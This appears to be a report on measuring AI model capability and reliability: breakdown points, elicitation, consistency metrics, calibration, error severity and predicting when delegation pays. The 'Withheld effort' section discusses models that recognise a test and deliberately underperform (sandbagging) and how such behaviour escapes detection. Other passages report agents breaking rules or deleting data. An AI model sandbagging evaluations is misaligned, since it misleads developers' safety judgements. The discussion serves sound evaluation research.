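Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, however large the puzzle, and never recovers from a mistake. Its chance of solving a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n disks is 0.999 raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1. The last column shows a model that makes a tenth as many errors:

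| Disks | Moves | Success at 99.9% per move | Success at 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
| 14 | 16,383 | practically 0% | 19% |

The first model is no different at 12 disks than at 8, but a chart with disks along the bottom makes it look as if the model loses its ability somewhere between them. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so four more disks give the model 16 times as many chances to fail. Plotted against moves, the same results decline smoothly, reaching 50% at 693 moves. The disk scale also makes progress look small, because cutting errors to a tenth moves the 50% point only from about 9.4 disks to 12.8.

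The shape of the curve is therefore weak evidence about how a model reasons. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) proposed that performance should decline gradually if a model truly reasons and collapse abruptly if it matches patterns. But the paper also includes the formula used above and notes that it produces a sharp collapse. By the paper's test, a solver that follows the right algorithm but makes an error once in a thousand moves would count as a pattern matcher.

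A constant error rate doesn't explain everything. With 99.9% accuracy per move, the first mistake in a failed eight-disk run would come nearly halfway through on average, much later than Shojaee and colleagues observed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10, a pattern that a fixed error rate wouldn't predict. Length doesn't explain the differences between puzzles either. The same error rate would give 98% success on Checker Jumping with four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves, but the models Shojaee and colleagues tested collapsed at about that size.

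Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a better description. They asked three models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle and supplied a simple rule for choosing each move, so the models didn't have to search for a solution. They also shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of requested moves grew. A constant, independent error rate fitted the data poorly, but a formula in which small errors build up until they cross a threshold fitted much better. Under this formula, accuracy stays near 100% for short tasks and then falls. The good fit doesn't prove errors arise this way, but it shows accuracy can collapse without a sudden loss of reasoning.

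### How models did in 2026

Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles graded into levels. Overall, GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%. On Tower of Hanoi, every model solved the first two levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro did far better than the other four on River Crossing, and GPT-5 Pro got furthest on Checker Jumping.

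These results need some of the same caution as Apple's. The researchers didn't raise the token limit for larger puzzles, and their "collapse" category combines incomplete answers with ones their program couldn't read. Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking solved Sudoku at the easiest level, and no model solved it at any higher level, which is strange for models that could solve much harder-looking problems. The puzzles and the answer format are worth checking before concluding that GPT-5 Pro can do only the easiest Sudokus. The Rubik's Cube results, by contrast, may be too high, because the prompt gave the sequence of turns that had scrambled the cube, and a model could solve it by reversing them.

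*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave models the winning strategy for Checker Jumping and asked for one move at a time, along with the resulting board position. Models made almost no errors on most moves but got a few wrong more than half the time. With 15 checkers of each colour, those few moves were enough to stop GPT-5.2 (at a low reasoning setting).

The errors were mostly in copying. The models wrote the board as a row of letters, and GPT-5.2 tended to add a B to a long run of Bs, while o4-mini tended to drop an R. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might prevent this, but they didn't test it. If they are right, the breakdown point depends in large part on how the puzzle is written.

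None of these studies covers the models released later in 2026, so the sizes at which models collapse are probably out of date.

### What better elicitation can recover

A failure in one long answer can disappear when the tester organises the work differently. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Their software asked for one move per request and repeated each request until one answer had come up a set number of times more than any other. It also discarded answers with warning signs, such as a wrong format. Relatively small models that don't reason before answering were good enough.

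Voting works because it turns a small advantage into near certainty. Suppose a model gives the right move 99% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and there is only one possible wrong move. If a move must lead by four votes to be chosen, the wrong one wins about once in 96 million steps. A run of a million steps then has about a 99% chance of being free of errors.

Voting helps a model like C from the earlier example, whose errors are random, but not one like B, which makes the same mistake every time. Some moves in Checker Jumping produce the same mistake every time, so voting stopped helping as the puzzles grew. Pushkin and Abbé got past these moves by having the model predict eight moves ahead from several nearby positions and combining the predictions. With 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini's success rate rose from 0% to 76%. Each solution used about 7 million tokens, 15 times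 as many as asking for each move once.

Changing the prompt can be enough to improve a model's score. Raju and Netrapalli prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash to multiply long numbers by first rewriting them as polynomials, which labels each digit with its place. With this prompt, Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary one. A tester who used only the ordinary prompt would have underestimated Flash, just as the first test of Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench underestimated that model by more than 50 points.

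Elicitation is never complete, because someone may always find a better prompt or scaffold. A claim that a model can't do something should therefore name the conditions. For example, saying that o4-mini can't solve Checker Jumping is a guess about every method that no one has tried. It is better to say that o4-mini fails at 13 checkers when asked for one move at a time, which another tester can check.

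### Withheld effort

A model may also do less than it could, sometimes by cutting a long answer short. Opus and Lawsen cite a model that listed some Tower of Hanoi moves, wrote that the pattern continued, and stopped to avoid making the answer too long. A grading program marks that as a failure, although the model may have been able to go on.

The drop in reasoning near the collapse might have a similar cause. Shojaee and colleagues took it as evidence of a limit on how far these models can extend their reasoning, while Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggested that models reason less when a problem seems too hard for them. Token counts alone can't distinguish these explanations, because a model would write less whether it stopped too early or couldn't make further progress. Asking for a few moves at a time removes most of the reason to cut an answer short, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed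 at eight disks, so stopping early can't be the whole explanation, at least for that model.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect. If a model recognises a test and performs below its ability, its score will be too low even if the items are sound, the budget is generous and the prompts are good. More runs would only measure the lowered score more precisely. Person fit can reveal a model that underperforms on selected items, but in the experiments of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues it missed most models that changed their behaviour on every item. Deliberate underperformance matters most when a developer argues that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous skill.

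### Checks before a failure counts

A tester can rule out most of the other explanations with a few checks:

1. **Can anyone solve the item?** The makers of *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents, reviewed all 580 tasks before release and found 101 that needed correcting. A person then completed a selection of the tasks that every model had failed on every run, using the same kind of tools. For puzzles, a search program can do this job, and it would have exposed the impossible River Crossing cases.
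2. **Is the answer key right?** Reviewing failed items finds errors quickly, but the tester also needs a random sample to estimate how many remain.
3. **Does a correct answer fit?** The limit has to leave room for the reasoning as well as the answer. Testers should report answers that were cut off or unreadable separately from wrong ones.
4. **Does the failure survive a change of method?** The tester should repeat the item, reword it, and try other tools and larger budgets, then publish what they tried.
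5. **Which step went wrong?** If the model can do every step separately, the failure is about length or record-keeping. The eight-disk failures of 2025 show that those models couldn't reliably write out 255 correct moves unaided, which is a narrower claim than that they couldn't reason.
6. **Does the cliff remain on another axis?** Plotting success against the number of steps, and comparing it with a constant error rate, shows how much of a sudden drop comes from the scale.
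7. **Does other evidence suggest the model can do better?** A model that fails an item but solves harder ones needing the same skill deserves another look, as does one that scores well below an earlier version of itself.

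## Kinds of failure: repeated or random, noticed or unnoticed, mild or severe

Genuine failures differ in whether they recur, whether the model gives any warning, and how much damage they do. Testers measure each separately because an overall accuracy score shows none of them.

### Outcome consistency

A repeated failure happens on every run of a task, and a random failure on only some runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) measures the difference with outcome consistency, which is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is a task's success rate over several runs. Each task contributes between 0, if it succeeds half the time, and 1, if it always succeeds or always fails. Model B from the earlier example always fails the same items, so it scores 1. Model C has a 60% chance of success on every item, so it scores 0.2², or 0.04.

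C would get that score only after a great many runs. With five runs per item, some results are unanimous by luck, which would raise C's average score to about 0.23. An earlier version of the formula made scores too low. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, it gave a 0 to every task without a unanimous result, even one with four successes out of five. The corrected formula gives that task 0.36.

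Outcome consistency also depends on accuracy. If C's chance of success rose from 60% to 95% on every item, its consistency would rise from 0.04 to 0.81, although its remaining failures would be just as random as before. A model that fails every attempt scores 1, the maximum. The measure is therefore most useful for comparing models of similar accuracy.

### One success in k runs, or k in k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of the same task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed. Pass@k matters when someone can check the runs and keep one that works, and pass^k matters when every run has to succeed. Yao and colleagues used pass^k in their 2024 paper on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

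A tester with more than k runs can estimate both by counting. If a model passes four runs out of five, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two passes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, but squaring gives slightly too high an estimate on average.

With a 90% chance of success on each run, eight independent runs all succeed only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). It is tempting to apply this formula to a model's average accuracy, but the result is right only if the model has the same chance on every task:

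| How the model averages 90% | At least one success in eight runs | Eight successes in eight runs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | over 99.9% | 43% |
| Always solves 80% of tasks, solves the rest half the time | 99.9% | 80% |
| Always solves 90% of tasks, never solves the rest | 90% | 90% |

Runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together because they share causes, such as a missing skill or an ambiguous instruction, so 43% usually underestimates the chance that an agent will succeed on all eight runs of one task. In all three rows, 43% is the correct chance of succeeding on eight different tasks drawn at random. Average accuracy is the better measure of whether an agent will get through a varied day's work, and pass^k is better for judging whether it will repeat a success.

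The difference is large in real data. METR found that, on tasks near its time horizon, GPT-5 always solved a third, always failed a third, and had mixed results on the rest. That split means it would solve about 67% of the tasks at least once in six runs (pass@6) and about 33% in all six (pass^6). If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, those figures would be 98% and 2%.

Testers can also require success on several versions of a request. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) gave models ten subtly different versions of each prompt and counted a prompt as passed only if the model succeeded on every version. GPT-5, the most reliable model in the study, scored 18.3% lower on this measure than on ordinary accuracy, and the worst model scored 61.8% lower. Qwen3-14B scored lower than the larger Qwen3-32B on the original prompts but higher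 when models had to succeed on all ten versions.

Testing a model only once can miss a complete failure. In July 2026, *Beyond accuracy* reported on twelve models used to automate medical assessment, each run three times. Several made no errors when they finished the task but failed completely on another run. A tester who saw only a good run would have ranked them among the best.

### Systematic and random error

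A model's error on a question can be partly systematic and partly random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two with a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the right answer and the model's average answer over many runs, and variance is the spread of the individual answers around that average. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance. On a pass-or-fail task scored by squared error, a model with success rate p has an average error of 1 − p, made up of (1 − p)² from bias and p(1 − p) from variance. All of B's error comes from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. C's error of 0.4 is 0.16 from bias plus 0.24 from variance, so its error-incoherence is 60%.

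A version of C that succeeded 90% of the time would have an error-incoherence of 90%. A high value therefore means that a model's failures vary from run to run, not that it fails often.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repair and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 answers per question. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Since harder questions usually take more reasoning, they also compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer answers were about as accurate, but variance made up a noticeably larger share of their error. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model may reason longer on the runs where it wavers between answers.

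As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy questions became more systematic. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the results were noisy. Averaging several answers from o4-mini left its bias unchanged but divided its variance by the number of answers, so averaging ten cut the variance to a tenth.

Long tasks don't always produce mostly random errors. In METR's test, GPT-5 solved some tasks on some runs and failed them on others. If it solved these tasks about half the time, then by the formula, variance accounts for only about a sixth of its error near the time horizon. Most of the error came from tasks it failed on every run.

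Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to fail through something like an industrial accident than through the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the random share of a model's error does not measure the total error. A model could make very few errors, nearly all of them random, and still competently pursue a harmful goal. The critique also notes that in most of the experiments larger models were no more incoherent than smaller ones. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the "Hot Mess" paper, replied that such measurements should predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. The team also agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of its writing overstated the implications.

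The critique is right about the size of errors and the mixed results for larger models. It accepts the finding about length, which matters most to users because it suggests that a second attempt is more likely to help on long tasks than on short ones.

### Errors that different models share

If one model keeps making the same mistake, a user might ask a different model to check its work. Suppose two models are each wrong on 5% of questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of questions. If half of each model's errors fall on the same questions, both are wrong on 2.5%, ten times as many.

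*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard with four-option questions, pairs of models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

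Some of this agreement may come from faulty questions, on which good models would choose the same "wrong" answer. About 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so faulty questions could account for around half the failures of a model that scores 88%. Random choice is also a low standard of comparison, because test writers often include one especially tempting wrong option.

Shared errors still have practical effects. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others without an answer key, it inflated the scores of less accurate models because it marked their wrong answers correct when they matched its own. They also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random. Some of those applicants may have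 been unsuitable for the job, so shared error may not account for the whole gap.

A smaller study found the same pattern in newer models. Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026), in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, gave models from five companies 100 questions in English and Turkish. The models answered 97.7% correctly. Five questions received two or more wrong answers, and the wrong answers to each question were identical. Five questions are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a second opinion can repeat the first one's error. The errors clustered in multistep probability calculations and in facts that had changed.

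### Confidence and abstention

A user is more likely to notice a failure if the model expresses doubt. Confidence calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. To measure it, testers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a model is right on 55% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, the gap for that group is 35 percentage points.

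A model can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its wrong answers get the same confidence as its right ones. To measure how well confidence distinguishes the two, testers pair every success with every failure and calculate the fraction of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. The result is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. This measure is often called discrimination, but this report calls it separation to avoid confusion with an item's discrimination.

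The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The following models all have 60% accuracy:

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Separation | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 90% when right, 80% when wrong | 0.38 | 1 | 0.26 |
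| 95% when right, 10% when wrong | 0.07 | 1 | 0.006 |

The model in the second row has the worst Brier score, but it would be very useful to someone who knew how its confidence relates to its errors. Accepting only answers above 85% confidence would remove every error. No threshold would separate right answers from wrong ones for the model that always reports 60%.

Abstention means declining to answer or passing the task to a person. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses four, and declining scores zero, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 80%. To set that threshold in advance, the model's confidence must closely match how often it is right (good calibration). Abstaining by this threshold helps only if confidence also tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones (good separation).

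### When models stopped declining

Training can raise accuracy and still leave users with more undetected errors. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a model gets 50 right, declines 40 and gets 10 wrong. Its successor gets 70 right, declines none and gets 30 wrong, three times as many as before.

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting text. They sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, and graded the questions by how hard people expected them to be. Larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, gave more correct answers overall, but they declined much less often than the early models and gave plausible wrong answers instead. By GPT-4, avoidance had almost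 disappeared.

Zhou and colleagues found that the models made more errors as questions got harder, but mostly did not decline to answer more often. The newer models improved mainly on medium and hard questions and kept making mistakes on easy ones. Apart from GPT-4 on the easier science questions, there was almost no range of difficulty where users could count on a correct answer. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they recognised as hard. Checking worked well enough only for easy additions and many of the anagrams, where an answer is simple to verify.

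Newer models did improve in one respect, as rewording a question changed their answers less. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers caused some of the other problems by adding harder training examples and penalising answers that sounded uncertain. The study left out models that use tools or reason at length, and most of its human participants were not experts.

In July 2025, *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, reported that the reasoning models of the time still failed on problems that people find easy. The researchers also rewrote famous puzzles to make them trivial. Models that solved the originals often failed the easy versions in ways that suggested they had memorised the original solution. These failures are systematic, so asking again would do little good. The results predate the models of 2026 and may not hold for them.

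How hard people find a question may become a worse guide to whether a model will fail as models reason more. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that question difficulty for GPT-OSS-20B matched difficulty for people less closely when the model had a larger reasoning budget. The researchers also trained small programs, called probes, to predict from the model's internal activity whether it would succeed, before it began to answer. At every budget, the probes predicted failures better than human difficulty did. Such probes could warn users about errors the model doesn't flag, but only where the operator can inspect the model's internals, which the usual access to leading commercial models doesn't allow.

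### Severity

Averages also hide rare but severe errors. Rabanser and colleagues describe two imaginary file-management agents, both with 80% accuracy. One occasionally misnames a folder or misplaces a file. The other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive and once overwrote a configuration file that took engineers hours to rebuild.

The severity measure has two parts, compliance and harm severity. Compliance is the share of tasks on which the agent breaks none of a set of rules, such as checking a customer's identity before opening an account. Harm severity covers the remaining tasks and gives the worst violation on each a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average weight gives the expected harm per task.

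Even this product can hide rare but severe violations. An agent that commits a minor violation on 10% of tasks has an expected harm of 0.025, and so does one that commits a severe violation on 2.5% of them. These scores are equal only because a severe violation is counted as four times as bad as a minor one, which is hard to defend if the severe violation is deleting a database and the minor one is a clumsy breach of procedure. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a related reason, and suggest treating any decline in safety as a reason to hold back deployment.

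Severe errors may also be too rare to appear in a test. If an agent makes such an error in one of every 100 attempts on average, a test with 130 independent attempts has a 27% chance of missing it. At one in 1,000, the chance is 88%. Five runs of 26 tasks give 130 attempts but cover only 26 situations, so the chance of missing a rare failure is probably higher than these figures.

### Fifteen models and twelve measures

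Rabanser and colleagues combined these measures to test 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing, files and multistep problems, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. They ran every task five times, reworded it in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the tools' data. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

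| Dimension | Measures | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same kinds of action, same order of actions, similar cost | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Share of accuracy kept after tool faults, format changes and rewording | Near the maximum for faults and formats, uneven for rewording |
| Predictability | Calibration, separation, Brier score | Better calibration; better separation only on τ-bench |
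| Safety | Compliance, harm severity | Fewer violations, but some severe ones |

The overall reliability score, an average of the first three dimensions, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

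Recent models, especially Claude models, were better calibrated than earlier ones, but all the agents were still overconfident on τ-bench. For most of them, discarding the least confident answers there raised accuracy no more than discarding answers at random. Compliance improved more clearly, and the newest models broke far fewer rules. Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

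Princeton's tracker makes it possible to compare agents with nearly the same accuracy:

| Rank by overall reliability | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Separation | Accuracy kept after rewording | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79.0% | 0.87 | 0.66 | 90% | 94% |
| 3 | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.54 | 90% | 99% |
| 4 | 79.1% | 0.81 | 0.65 | 85% | 97% |
| 7 | 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.64 | 96% | 91% |
| 9 | 49.9% | 0.67 | 0.57 | 87% | 93% |

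The second-ranked agent's confidence better predicted which tasks it had solved, but the agent broke rules on 6% of tasks, compared with 1% for the third-ranked agent. A bank might prefer the third, while someone who can review doubtful answers might prefer the second. The smaller differences in the table could be due to chance, especially with so few τ-bench tasks.

The formula for consistency may partly explain why the scores barely improved. The least accurate agent in the tracker solved 16.7% of tasks and had an outcome consistency of 0.80, mostly because it failed the same tasks every time. As a model goes from failing nearly every task to solving about half, its consistency score can fall even if it does no worse on any task.

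The robustness results depend on how much the tester changes the environment. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) found that agents that handled reworded prompts well were brittle when the task's structure changed. These structural changes included renaming functions throughout a program and moving a bug's description into a separate tracking system that the agent had to consult. Rabanser and colleagues made milder changes, such as new date formats, and acknowledge that these covered only some of what agents encounter in real use.

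The study lists other limits too. Each benchmark was run with only one scaffold, and a different one might change the results. The model that judged safety can make mistakes. The agents also ran without deliberate randomness wherever the provider allowed it, so agents set up for the highest accuracy may be less consistent than the study suggests.

### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

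Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers can't just raise accuracy and ignore reliability, because current agents are far from perfect and testers keep moving to harder tasks. They accept that accuracy would be enough for a perfect model, since a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully report 100% confidence every time. In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that reliability would stop mattering for unsupervised, high-stakes work only at an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. They don't think agents based on language models are on track to reach that, but they say this judgement could prove wrong.

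They also concede that progress in reliability, though slower than progress in accuracy, may not be slow in absolute terms. If their trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability within three years. They expect progress to slow instead, with the step from 99% to 99.9% about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%, but two years of data are not enough to tell which forecast is right.

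Some uses don't require consistency. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be nearly useless, so Rabanser and colleagues let users leave out measures that conflict with their purpose.

The redundancy argument is strongest for consistency. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has an outcome consistency of 0.96, even if its failures are completely random. The argument is much weaker for warnings and severity. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a day with 99% accuracy fails 100 of them, and the operator can't tell from its accuracy whether it will flag those failures or whether one of them will erase a customer's records.

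## Do breakdown points predict reliability in deployment?

Anyone who hands work to a model wants to know which tasks it will get right. A breakdown point looks more useful for this than headline accuracy, which mixes easy and hard tasks. The argument for relying on breakdown points in deployment has four premises:

1. Users need a high success rate on the tasks they hand over.
2. Users can place those tasks on the test's difficulty scale.
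3. The curve fitted to the test results also holds for real work.
4. The curve contains information that accuracy lacks.

Each premise holds for some kinds of work and fails for others.

### When handing over a task pays

Suppose a successful result is worth 100 to the user, a failure costs 900, and each run costs 10. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average gain per task is

100p − 900(1 − p) − 10 = 1,000p − 910

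Handing over the task therefore pays only if p is above 91%. In general, if a success is worth V, a failure costs F and a run costs R, the model's success rate has to exceed (F + R) / (V + F). With V at 100 and R at 10, the cost of failure makes a very large difference:

| Cost of a failure | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 100 | 55% |
| 900 | 91% |
| 9,900 | 99.1% |

A bad slogan suggestion wastes only the cost of the run, so a model that usually fails can still be worth using. A payment to the wrong account may belong in the last row of the table.

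Checking the results lowers the required success rate. If review costs 30 per result and catches every failure, the model needs to succeed only 40% of the time. If the reviewer misses one failure in ten, the required rate rises to 68%. A good alternative to the model also raises the required rate. If a reliable person would do the task for 60, leaving a gain of 40, the unchecked model must succeed 95% of the time to be the better choice. Users therefore need high success rates only where failures are expensive and hard to catch.

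A 50% breakdown point can't show whether a task clears any of the higher thresholds. On tasks at its 50% horizon, the model in the first example would lose the user 410 per task. Model X from the earlier comparison has twice the 50% horizon of Model Y, but at a 91% success rate X can do tasks of about 9 minutes and Y, with its steeper slope, can do tasks of about 26 minutes.

Failures may also be harder to fix on longer tasks. Thomas Kwa of METR warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. A better model might need human help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complex and take more work to fix. In that case, longer tasks require a higher success rate even though the model succeeds at them less often.

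### Human time as a scale for real work

A time horizon is useful only if users can estimate how long a task would take a person and if longer tasks are harder for the model. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* offers a check on the second condition. It describes 240 paid projects that freelancers completed on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and three human judges compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which most judges think a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

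The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was released. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Better models explain only part of the rise, because the testers also improved the set-up. They raised the budget from $30 per project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and added a second agent that criticises the work until it approves it or the budget runs out.

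The models did no worse, and if anything slightly better, on projects that had taken people longer, so the Center for AI Safety concluded that a time horizon would not fit the data. Current models can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they can do some coding and digital art in minutes that takes a person hours. Many of the failures that Scale Labs found in the first round could happen on a project of any length. About 46% of the failed projects had amateurish work, 36% were incomplete, and 18% had corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files.

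Low success rates probably don't explain this result, although they do make a slope hard to detect. If success fell with project length as gently as it does for a model with a slope of 0.6 on METR's tasks, Fable 5 should have succeeded on about 23% of the shorter half of the projects and 8% of the longer half. A gap that large should be visible with 240 projects.

METR's horizons also overestimate success on these projects. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's suite, close to the median length of a Remote Labor Index project. If the same curve applied to these projects, the model would have succeeded on roughly half of them, but it succeeded on 4.2%. METR does not claim that its curves apply to architecture or animation, and the projects were judged against a professional's standard instead of by an automatic test. Still, a user who took "12 hours" as a general measure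 of the model's ability would have overestimated its success rate on these projects about twelvefold.

The time a task takes a human is therefore a usable measure of its difficulty for software and similar work, but a poor one across a broad mix of remote jobs. A user with such a mix needs another measure.

### Predicting success from rated demands

The ADeLe project, mentioned earlier for its ratings of what each item demands, offers one. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, used those ratings to predict whether a model would succeed on a particular item. They worked in four steps:

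1. They collected 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.
2. GPT-4o rated each item from 0 to 5 or above on 18 scales. Eleven of the scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the item is and how much material it contains. Five people rated a sample, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with their consensus.
3. They ran 15 models on all the items and estimated each model's ability on each scale, defined as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Each model therefore has 18 breakdown points.
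4. For each model, they trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, to predict success on an item from its 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess.

The ratings can explain results that look contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy half of the mathematics benchmark OlymMATH and 13.3% on the hard half. Its quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K item requires levels of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, while typical items in the hard half of OlymMATH require about 4 and sometimes 5. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easy half of OlymMATH, but the model scored slightly lower on it, at 59.1%. This is because GPQA also requires scientific knowledge.

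To test the predictions, the team held back some items, then whole tasks, then whole benchmarks. They compared the random forest with two programs that predicted success from the text of the question. One was a language model trained for the purpose, and the other was a random forest that used an average of numerical codes for the words. The table gives each method's separation, the measure used earlier for stated confidence (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing):

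| Items to predict | Rated demands | Trained language model | Word averages | Model's average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Rated demands had their largest advantage on new benchmarks, the closest of the three to an unfamiliar job. Their predicted probabilities were also more accurate, off by an average of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks, compared with 12 for the trained language model.

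These gains could be worth a good deal to a user. OpenAI's o1 solved 84.3% of the items, so in the delegation example, a user who handed over everything would lose 67 per item. The user could instead hand over only items with a predicted success rate above 91%. According to the 2025 preprint of the same title by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, o1's separation was 0.85 on familiar tasks and 0.71 on new benchmarks. If the predicted probabilities are accurate, and the scores for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, a separation of 0.85 would let the user hand over about 54% of the items and gain about 30 per item, averaged over the whole pool. At 0.71, the user could hand over only 30% of the items and would gain about 9.

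Average accuracy is a weak baseline because it predicts the same chance of success for every item, which gives it 0.50 in every row. A user could also predict success from a model's accuracy in the relevant subject, which is almost as simple. Zhou and colleagues tested classifying items by subject and, separately, by level of learning, and both predicted success less well than the demand ratings.

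The study gives good evidence that rating tasks in advance helps to predict success, but weaker evidence that breakdown points do. The random forest used the ratings directly, not the 18 ability estimates, and Zhou and colleagues consider it a better predictor than a comparison of abilities with demands. The predictions were also least reliable for reasoning models on unfamiliar tasks, where users in 2026 most need them. When the items came from new benchmarks, separation fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, and the other reasoning models had similar drops. The team attributes part of this to a shortage of items hard enough to challenge the strongest models, and far more capable models have appeared since.

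Every outcome in the study was also an answer to a benchmark question. The same is true of two comparisons described earlier. Li and colleagues found that ability estimates ranked models more consistently than accuracy across related chemistry tests, and Hofmann and colleagues found that these estimates better predicted a model's rank on another benchmark. Difficulty-based measures did better than accuracy in all three studies, but none of the studies used results from deployed systems.

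### Passing the tests and passing review

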